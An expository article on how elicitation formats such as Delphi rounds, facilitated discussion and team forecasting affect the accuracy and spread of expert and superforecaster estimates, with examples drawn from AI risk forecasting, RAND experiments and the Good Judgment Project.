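# How elicitation format shapes expert and forecaster estimates of AI risk

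## What an elicitation format is and how it affects a group estimate

Expert elicitation means asking people for numerical judgments about something nobody can yet measure, then combining their answers into an estimate with a stated uncertainty. It supplies many of the figures in public debate about artificial intelligence, such as the year by which machines will outperform humans at most work, or the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Some exercises ask domain experts, such as AI researchers, while others ask superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments who may know little about AI.

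*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about the technical side of AI risk estimates, records doubts about how well expert elicitation suits the subject. Few people understand both AI development and the fields in which the harm would occur, experts of any kind are scarce, and the procedures take a lot of time and money. Organisers can do little about the supply of experts, but they control how they ask for estimates.

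The elicitation format is everything about how organisers collect judgments apart from the choice of people. It comes down to six decisions:

- Wording and answer scale. An organiser can ask "how likely is this by 2040?" (a fixed-years question) or "by what year is this 50% likely?" (a fixed-probabilities question), and can take the answer as a percentage, as odds or as a choice among ranges. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, note that a change of framing can shift estimates by ten to 15 years even when the definition of the target stays the same.
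- Anonymity. Under anonymity, participants cannot link an estimate or an argument to a named colleague, though the organisers usually can. A junior researcher can then contradict a famous one at no cost.
- Rounds. A round is one occasion on which every participant gives or revises an estimate. Between rounds the organisers may show people the group's numbers, its reasons, both or neither.
- Discussion. Participants may exchange nothing, write comments, or talk, with or without a facilitator.
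- Time. People may have two minutes for a question or several months.
- Medium. The exercise may run on a form, a web platform, a video call or in a room.

Named procedures combine several of these choices. The Delphi method uses anonymity, repeated rounds and summaries of the group's answers between rounds. In the IDEA protocol, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes as a modified Delphi process, participants give private estimates before and after a facilitated discussion. So when one procedure outperforms another, it is rarely clear from the comparison which choice made the difference.

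### Scoring a forecast

The accuracy of an estimate is how close it comes to what happens. Measuring it takes a scoring rule and a question that has resolved, meaning that its outcome is known. The most common rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed coding the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squaring the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averaging the squares over all the forecasts. A lower score is better. Brier added up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. Most later work on yes/no questions counts the squared difference for only one outcome, so its scale runs from 0 to 1.

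Ten real rain forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19 on the original scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The rule has a property that statisticians call being proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. Suppose someone believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$. On the 0-to-1 scale the expected score is

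$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Exaggeration and timid hedging both cost something.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the numbers at the top of the scale were too high. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who says 30% every day for ten days, when it rains on three of them, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not distinguish the rainy days from the dry ones.

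Both measures need a supply of resolved questions, which the central questions about AI risk do not provide. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), because it has not occurred. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts. Even when a question about a rare event resolves "no", we learn very little about whose forecast was better. If two forecasters give 1% and 5% to a catastrophe by 2030 and none comes, their scores on that question are 0.0001 and 0.0025, a difference that a single ordinary question would outweigh.

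So far, people's accuracy on short-run questions gives little help in deciding whose estimate of AI catastrophe to believe. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes and reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

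Another option is metaprediction, in which people forecast other people's answers. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends it for this subject, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' forecasts and others to predict real outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But that test required questions whose answers could be checked. On other questions, the method rewards forecasters for matching each other and cannot detect a mistake they all share.

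A weather service with a bad forecasting procedure finds out within days. A panel that estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 gets no such correction, so people can judge how much weight its estimate deserves only by looking at who took part and how the organisers asked them.

### One number from many

Organisers usually summarise a panel's answers as a single figure, and the choice of summary can matter as much as anything in the format. If five forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 11.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 5.7%. The last method converts each probability $p$ to odds $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it equivalently, and perhaps more naturally, as averaging the logarithms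 of the odds.

The three summaries react to different people:

| Forecasts (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 40 | 11.6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 80 | 19.6 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 0.01, 2, 5, 10, 40 | 11.4 | 5 | 2.3 |

One very high estimate of AI risk can largely determine a group's mean. One extremely low estimate hardly changes the mean but can more than halve the geometric mean of odds, and an estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other forecasts. The median is largely unaffected by extreme estimates at either end, even when they come from well-informed forecasters.

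The correct way to summarize a group's forecasts depends on why the forecasters differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this for two sources. Suppose they report 30% and 80%. If each number is right under one of two equally likely interpretations of the situation, the correct estimate is the plain average, 55%. If the sources started from the same even odds and then saw independent evidence, their odds multiply, which gives 63%. If both are repeating the same evidence, the correct estimate is the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 57%. AI risk forecasters probably fall somewhere among these cases, because they read many of the same papers but also disagree about what sort of world the papers describe.

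*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives another argument for averaging log-odds, which is that the result is the same whether new evidence is applied before or after the averaging. Suppose two forecasters say 10% and 50%, and then evidence arrives that should triple anyone's odds. They move to 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their odds moves from 25% to 50%, the same as if the evidence had been applied to the pooled figure directly. The plain mean is 50% if the forecasters update first but 56% if their estimates are averaged first. The same paper notes that log-odds averaging has performed very well on real data. That performance could only be measured on questions that resolved, and it may not carry over to probabilities of 1% or less.

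### Spread, agreement and error

The spread of a group is how far apart its members' estimates lie. For the mean, an exact identity ties spread to error. Write $x_i$ for the estimates, $\bar{x}$ for their mean and $\theta$ for the true value. Each person's error splits into two parts,

$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta).$$

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean always average to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

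$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

In words, the squared error of the group mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates.

Suppose three people forecast that some AI milestone will arrive in 2030, 2035 and 2060, and it arrives in 2029. Their errors are 1, 6 and 31 years, so the average squared error is about 332.7. The mean forecast is about 2041.7, and the variance of the forecasts is about 172.2. The squared error of the mean is the average squared error minus the variance, or about 160.4, so the mean is off by about 12.7 years.

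The identity guarantees only that the group's squared error never exceeds its members' average squared error, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. The group can still do worse than most of its members, as it does here, where two of the three did better than the mean. A more diverse panel is also not necessarily more accurate, since adding a wild guess raises both the variance and the average individual error.

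Suppose the three then talk and change their answers to 2040, 2042 and 2043. The mean has not moved, so the group's squared error is still 160.4. The average individual squared error has fallen by about half, to 162, and the variance has fallen to 1.6. An outsider who saw only the second set of answers would think the panel knew the date to within three years or so, but the milestone came eleven years before the earliest answer. The two people who started out close to the truth are now much further from it, and the average individual error fell only because the third person's error was so large to begin with.

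When people see each other's estimates, the spread usually falls between rounds, which is called convergence. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers and found that variance fell in 90% of them. They also state the identity for changes between rounds, in which the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. So when variance falls, the average individual's accuracy always improves more, or worsens less, than the group's. In trials with unrestricted discussion, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's mean had moved away from the truth.

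This resolves some of the apparent conflict in the literature, because some studies measure individual error and others measure group error. An organiser who plans to publish a single pooled number should care about group error, and a finding that discussion made participants more accurate does not show whether it made the pooled number more accurate.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran the best-known experiment showing the drawbacks of sharing answers within a group. They gave 144 participants simple estimation tasks. Seeing others' answers made the estimates less diverse without reducing the group's error. Lorenz and colleagues also report that the truth more often fell at the edge of the range of answers, and that participants became more confident but no more accurate. Someone who sees only a panel's results could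 therefore mistake agreement and confidence for accuracy.

### What talk does to a group

Discussion lets everyone in a group use facts that only one of them had. It also correlates their errors, because a flaw in a persuasive argument they have all heard pushes their estimates in the same direction.

Sharing evidence can lead a group to the wrong choice even when everyone is honest. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group choosing between two options, with five pieces of evidence for the better option and four for the worse. Three people each hold three pieces, and at first two of them favour the better option. The third disagrees and discloses two pieces of evidence for the worse one. Each of the others now holds two pieces for the better option and three for the worse, so they switch. Because everyone now agrees, nobody has a reason to share more, and the evidence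 that would have corrected the mistake stays private. In very large groups, the model still tends to produce a reversal like this, but if enough supporters of the better option remain, they disclose their own evidence and are likely to win the group back. Elicitation panels often have a dozen members or fewer, so the result for very large groups doesn't guarantee that they would recover.

Correlated error limits what a panel can gain from its size. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case makes the point. Let $n$ forecasters have errors that average out to zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error of their mean is

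$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3, twenty forecasters are worth about three independent ones, and no number of extra recruits can raise that above 3.3.

Sharing good information in discussion lowers the variance $\sigma^2$ but also raises the correlation $\rho$. For ten forecasters with a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the expected squared error of their mean is 19. If discussion halves the variance but raises the correlation to 0.5, that error rises to 27.5, so the panel's mean becomes less accurate even though each member has improved. If discussion instead cuts the variance to 25 and raises the correlation to 0.5, the error falls to 13.8, and the panel's mean improves along with its members.

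Experiments have had mixed results, as this arithmetic suggests. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which feedback between rounds, as statistics or as arguments, improved accuracy over no feedback, and describes it as surprising that Lorenz and colleagues found no such gain. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the structure of the network through which people influence each other does not by itself determine whether that influence improves accuracy. A network in which a few people have most of the influence can help or harm, depending on how the initial estimates were distributed.

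## Anonymous rounds: the Delphi experiments

The Delphi method is meant to let a panel exchange information without the social pressure of a discussion, so the panelists never meet. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed it around 1950.

### What each part is for

One of the inventors, who usually published as Olaf Helmer, described a version with four questionnaires in Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. On a numerical question, an exercise of that period typically ran like this:

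1. Each panellist sends in a private estimate.
2. The organiser works out the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and sends both to everyone. Panellists reconsider. Those outside the middle half either move or give a reason for staying where they are.
3. The organiser edits the reasons, leaves out the names and sends them round with the new figures. Panellists answer again and may add counterarguments.
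4. Panellists see the counterarguments and answer for the last time. The median of these answers is the panel's estimate.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, matched Delphi's main features to known faults of committees. Committees tend to follow whoever talks most, although there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Anonymity removes the talker's advantage and makes it easier for panellists to back down, because nobody has heard them defend their first answer. Much of what people say in a meeting serves their own interests or the group's, and the organiser's summary leaves that out. Committees also press dissenters to conform. Dalkey cited the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose confederates gave obviously wrong answers to see whether a real participant would go along. A Delphi panel never has to agree, because the organiser can take the median of any set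 of answers.

Some social pressure remains in anonymous rounds. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology and concluded that panellists still feel a pull towards consensus, and that they may read a colleague's stated confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. In the laboratory experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw only summary feedback on the group's answers, but it still influenced them substantially.

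### The first exercise

In RAND's first Delphi study, seven panellists estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panellists were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and that further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, reducing the ratio of highest to lowest from 100 to about two.

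RAND completed the report in 1951 and kept it secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then published an account of the experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They wrote that its aim was "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

The panel came close to a consensus, but nobody could tell whether it was reliable, because the true number is unknown and a narrower range is not by itself evidence of accuracy. The method spread anyway, and by 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were planned, under way or recently finished, mostly in industry.

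### Tests against known answers

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND began experiments using questions whose answers the experimenters knew but the participants did not. The participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. The team collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions.

Two of the experiments compared anonymous rounds with conversation. In one, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions face to face and ten by questionnaire. In the conversations, each group had a randomly chosen leader, listed everything it knew, tried several ways of estimating the answer, and then reached a consensus if possible. The questionnaire sessions had four rounds. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the face-to-face consensus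 on 7. If the two methods were equally likely to be closer on each question, a result at least this favourable to the questionnaires would occur about 13% of the time, and Dalkey accepted that the result was not significant on its own.

In the other experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave final answers. Feedback improved the group's median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. Discussion then improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8, even though the experimenters had told the groups which biases to guard against.

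Dalkey also reported a doctoral study by Campbell that came closer to real forecasting. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-term predictions of 16 economic indices. Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of them, and forecasts by teams that chose their own methods were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had each group meet and agree on a few of the forecasts. After meeting, the two Delphi groups' forecasts were worse in seven of nine cases, while the other two groups' forecasts were better in six of nine. One reading is that discussion helped the groups that had not yet pooled what they knew and only added noise for the Delphi groups, but nine cases on each side are too few to establish that.

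The larger test was whether a second round improves a group's answer. Across 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, stayed the same on 80 and moved away on 51. Reconsidering the question does not by itself explain the gain. When participants answered again without seeing anyone else's answers, the median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 9 in one experiment, and improved on 4 and worsened on 7 in another.

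Accuracy improved slightly, but the spread of answers narrowed much more. Dalkey wrote that "too much convergence has occurred". The further a participant's answer lay from the first-round median, the more likely they were to change it and the larger the change. Among participants equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, so feedback seems to have prompted some of them to use knowledge they had neglected in the first round. Dalkey described this as two forces acting on each participant, with the pull of the median much stronger than the other.

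Dalkey then separated the holdouts, who kept their first answers, from the swingers, who changed them. The holdouts had been more accurate in the first round, which explains part of the improvement. The group's mean lies between the means of these two subgroups, so when the swingers move toward the group, its mean shifts toward the holdouts, who are usually nearer the truth.

Most of the change in estimates happens in the early rounds. In RAND's experiments, the spread of estimates narrowed mainly between the first two rounds (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*). In a newer online experiment, reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median participant's error was 11.9 in the first round, 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

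### Delphi against averages and committees

The standard review, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), covers studies comparing Delphi with two simpler methods, averaging independent answers and holding an ordinary meeting. Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical averages in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two.

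Twelve wins in fourteen decided comparisons are unlikely to be luck. Five wins in six are weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine. A tally of wins also doesn't show how large each win was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so some of its advantage over ordinary meetings may come from structure of any kind.

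They also had doubts about the studies, because the laboratory versions differed from the original method in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback. They thought a Delphi run to the original specification might do better. That is possible, but hardly anyone had tested it. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that validation studies are few and often omit conditions a reader would need to know.

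A later experiment is consistent with the review. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) compared several procedures with a simple average of participants' own estimates. Delphi was more accurate than the average. Nominal groups, in which people write down their views alone before discussing them, and prediction markets, in which people trade on the answer, improved little on it. The participants nevertheless preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, so the more accurate procedure is not necessarily the more popular one. In Dalkey's experience in the 1960s, by contrast, panels accepted a Delphi result more readily than a negotiated consensus.

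### A bare median or other people's reasons

In the simplest Delphi exercises, panellists see only numbers. In others, they also see the arguments behind the numbers, which takes more work because somebody has to write, edit and read those arguments.

Dalkey tested whether exchanging reasons improved the estimates. In one group, participants whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain themselves, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group also answered three times but saw no reasons. Giving and reading reasons did not make the estimates more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds. Dalkey thought this might be because the participants had no new facts to exchange and were only "piling opinion on opinion". Hard information might have had a different effect, but the experiments did not include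 any.

Other results suggest that sharing reasons improves accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* cites a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics. In the paper's own experiment, students answered 16 general-knowledge questions twice, with 92 to 96 people in each condition. Some worked alone, and their second answers were no more accurate than their first on any question. Others spent 90 seconds per question in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, where they could see everyone's estimates and confidence ratings and explain their own. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. On the top speed of the world's fastest train, for example, the typical error fell from 86 to 64 miles per hour. The result was the same whether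 people were paid for their own accuracy or for the group's.

That experiment measured the errors of individuals, whose estimates also moved closer together on 13 or 14 of the 16 questions, depending on the payment scheme. The improvement may partly reflect this convergence, so it does not show how much the pooled answer improved. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of sharing reasons from that of sharing numbers, because the students who chatted received both.

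Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, used a design that can separate these effects. Each participant gives an opinion, receives information such as other people's opinions, and may then revise, without a live group. This lets experimenters change one thing at a time. They varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions. People were more likely to change their forecasts with small and large groups than with medium-sized ones, but group size did not affect how much the changes improved the forecasts.

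The same paper lists more than a dozen features of the people, the situation and the method that could determine whether opinions improve, including task difficulty, the time available and the style of facilitation. Experiments on feedback have differed in many of these, so it is not surprising that their results conflict on whether sharing panellists' reasons helps. The case for sharing reasons is strongest where panellists know different facts, which is more likely in a mixed group of specialists than among students answering almanac questions.

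### Sackman's critique

RAND also published the best-known attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. Sackman found that organisers chose "experts" in ways nobody else could replicate, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. He also found that vague questions produced ambiguous results and that panellists gave snap judgments on complex matters. He called the convergence "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and argued that the accuracy of Delphi estimates would remain suspect as long as nobody checked them against independent outcomes. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally.

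Some of these complaints apply to almost any way of asking experts. Sackman did not compare Delphi with other forecasting techniques, and conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". In a 1975 reply, Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi projects had been poorly run, but blamed the projects rather than the method.

The complaint about validation now has a better answer, because most of the studies that Rowe and Wright counted favour Delphi over the plain average on questions that researchers can check. This does not help much with forecasts for 2050, though, and the charge of group suggestion still has force. Dalkey's own data partly support that charge, since participants were drawn much more strongly to the median than to the true answer.

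### Two experiments that seem to disagree

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues described in the previous section resembles a Delphi exercise in which participants exchange no reasons. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, they saw a summary statistic of the group's answers for a third of the questions, every individual answer for another third, and nothing new for the rest. Either kind of feedback made the estimates less diverse and did not make the group more accurate.

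Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, and had them answer each question three times. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In the centralised groups, one person was connected to everybody. Control groups saw no one else's answers. In the decentralised groups, the mean became more accurate even as the answers grew more alike. The centralised groups tended to move towards the central person's answer, so whether they improved or got worse depended on that answer.

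A little algebra shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose that person $i$ starts with the estimate $x_i$, sees the group mean $\bar{x}$, and keeps a weight $a_i$ on the first estimate. The revised estimate is

$$x_i' = a_i x_i + (1-a_i)\bar{x} = \bar{x} + a_i(x_i-\bar{x}).$$

Averaging over the group gives the new mean,

$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i(x_i-\bar{x}).$$

The last term is the covariance between how firmly people hold their estimates and what those estimates are. If everyone is equally firm, this covariance is zero and the mean does not move, however much the group converges. If the firmest people are mostly on the same side of the mean as the truth, the mean moves towards the truth. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that more accurate participants revised less, and Dalkey's holdouts had behaved in much the same way.

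When everyone instead sees one central person's estimate $c$, that person's error can dominate the result, because the mean shifts by a further $(1-\bar{a})(c-\bar{x})$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average weight people keep on their own estimates.

Suppose five panellists forecast that an event will happen in 2030, 2034, 2036, 2050 and 2060, and it happens in 2035. The mean forecast is 2042, seven years late, and the forecasts span 30 years. The table shows how four patterns of revision would change these results.

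| How people revise | Revised answers | Mean | Error of mean (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 2036, 2038, 2039, 2046, 2051 | 2042 | 7 | 15 |
| Same, but the two most accurate do not move | 2036, 2034, 2036, 2046, 2051 | 2040.6 | 5.6 | 17 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 2034 | 2032, 2034, 2035, 2042, 2047 | 2038 | 3 | 15 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 2060 | 2045, 2047, 2048, 2055, 2060 | 2051 | 16 | 15 |

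The range roughly halves in every row, but the error of the mean falls to three years in one row and more than doubles in another.

The arithmetic does not fully explain why Lorenz and colleagues saw no gain. Nobody in their groups had a special position either, so the shape of the network cannot be the whole difference. Their study had 144 participants and may have been too small to detect an improvement that appeared in a study with nearly ten times as many. The link between firmness and accuracy probably also varies with the questions, because people are better at recognising what they know on some subjects than on others. The reanalysis by Almaatouq and colleagues suggests that the distribution of the first estimates may matter too.

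The measured effect of feedback also depends on whether researchers track the mean or the median. Dalkey's first-round answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000, with a long tail of very high guesses. In a milder example, five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400, so the mean is 100 and the median is 30. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the mean stays at 100 but the median rises to 65. A researcher would therefore find no effect using the mean but a large one using the median, good or bad depending on the true answer. If everyone moved halfway to the median instead, the median would stay at 30 and the mean would drop to 65.

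*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using the differences between people who resist social influence and people who follow it. Applying this to AI timelines would require knowing why someone resists. A researcher may keep an estimate because they know something others don't, or because they have spent years defending a position in public. Anonymity weakens the second motive but doesn't remove it, and no outcomes yet show which motive is more common among AI forecasters.

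### How to read a narrow final range

Dalkey's data also show that a panel's agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. Questions with widely scattered first answers had larger errors on average, but the correlation between the spread of the answers and the error of the median was only 0.26, so the spread was a poor guide to the error on any single question. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than in the first round. If an independent panel and a panel that has been through feedback both end up with a range of ten years, the independent panel's range is better evidence that its median is accurate.

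Participants' average rating of their own competence or confidence on a question tracked the group's error on that question. The experimenters could predict the error better from the rating and the spread of answers together than from either alone. But selecting the participants who rated themselves highest did not produce a more accurate subgroup. An organiser can therefore learn something by asking panellists how well they know each topic, though it would be a mistake to drop those who say they know little.

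The spread of best guesses also understates a panel's uncertainty. In two experiments, Dalkey's team asked each participant for a low, a middle and a high estimate, then combined the answers into one distribution for the group. This distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of point estimates. People who agree on a best guess may all be very unsure of it, and a Delphi exercise that collects only best guesses does not record that uncertainty.

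Both problems are easy to fix. Sackman asked whether Delphi reports should show the full dispersion of first-round answers. This would let readers see how much of the final agreement existed before anyone saw the median. Asking for ranges as well as best guesses would show how sure the panellists were. Dalkey's students had no difficulty giving ranges, which somewhat surprised the team.

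## Discussion in teams: the Good Judgment Project

Most of the Delphi experiments asked about facts that somebody could look up. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested forecasts of future events instead. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments on its own forecasters. It produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years, as well as the first superforecasters.

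### How the tournament worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes those two years, which covered 199 questions. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. They came from many fields, and the organisers did not pick them for their knowledge of the questions.

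In the first year the organisers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to nine conditions, which crossed three kinds of training with three ways of working:

- alone;
- alone, but with a view of how other people's forecasts were distributed, much like Delphi feedback without reasons;
- in an online team of up to 25 people.

Training took about 45 minutes. One module taught forecasters to think through scenarios with tools such as decision trees. The other, on probability, taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources and to watch for overconfidence. The rest of the forecasters got no training.

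Team members did not have to agree on a forecast. They posted news articles, reasons and criticism on a website, and each entered a personal forecast, which they could change until the question closed, after 102 days on average. The site did not systematically display teammates' forecasts, so members saw each other's numbers only if someone shared them. The article doesn't mention whether members used their real names, so it is unclear how anonymous the teams were. Everyone who forecast at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy was rewarded only with status. Leader boards listed the top 10% in each condition, and team members also saw how their team's median score compared with those of other teams.

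### What teams and training changed

Both made forecasters more accurate. The table gives average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. It uses the original 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better and a 50% forecast on a yes/no question always scores 0.5.

| Condition | Year 1, first week | Year 1, last week | Year 2, first week | Year 2, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
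| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | – | – | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Forecasters did better when they saw the crowd's numbers, and better still when they worked in teams. Team members scored 5% to 17% better than people with the same training who worked alone in a question's first week, and 29% to 38% better in its last week. Teams presumably help largely by finding and sharing news, and there is more news as the deadline approaches. The team advantage remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people first forecast a question and how often they updated.

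The benefit of a 45-minute training module lasted a whole forecasting season of eight to ten months. In the second year, the module mostly helped people who worked alone.

Discussion may not fully explain the team effect. Team members also received extra training in criticising each other constructively and holding the group to high standards of evidence, and they could compare their team's score with other teams' scores. Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and keen forecasters probably write more comments anyway.

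Teams could also be wrong together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the rate for past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

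All these scores measure the error of individuals, not of a pooled forecast. Averaging cancels much of the random noise in individual forecasts whether or not the forecasters talk to each other, so if teams help mainly by reducing noise, averaging alone would provide some of the same gain. Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, cite a statistical analysis by Satopää and colleagues that attributes half of the gain from teams to less noise, a quarter to less bias and a quarter to better information. Teams therefore probably improve a pooled forecast by less than the table shows for individuals.

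Ferreiro and colleagues reanalysed forecasts by 3,067 members of 88 of the project's teams and found that the average of a team's forecasts beat its individual members' forecasts for as long as a question was open. Averaging alone nearly guarantees that, so the result doesn't show that discussion improved the average.

### The first superforecasters

After the first year, the organisers took the five best forecasters from each of the 12 conditions, including the prediction markets, and put these 60 "superforecasters", about the top 2%, into five teams of 12. If their first-year results had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second year, but they beat every other group by a wide margin. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they did not regress to the mean for two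 years in a row. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, their combined forecasts were about 30% better than those of the intelligence community.

The project did not assign superforecaster status at random, so superforecasters' scores reflect the effects of a flattering title and very good teammates as well as skill. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. In a later study of the tournament's teams, Tingley, Chang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff, and found that teamwork itself had an effect.

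### Teams against markets

In a prediction market, the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as the group's probability. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, alone or in teams. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the tournament to markets or polls and compared the two on 261 events over two seasons. The organisers ranked traders by earnings and poll forecasters by Brier scores.

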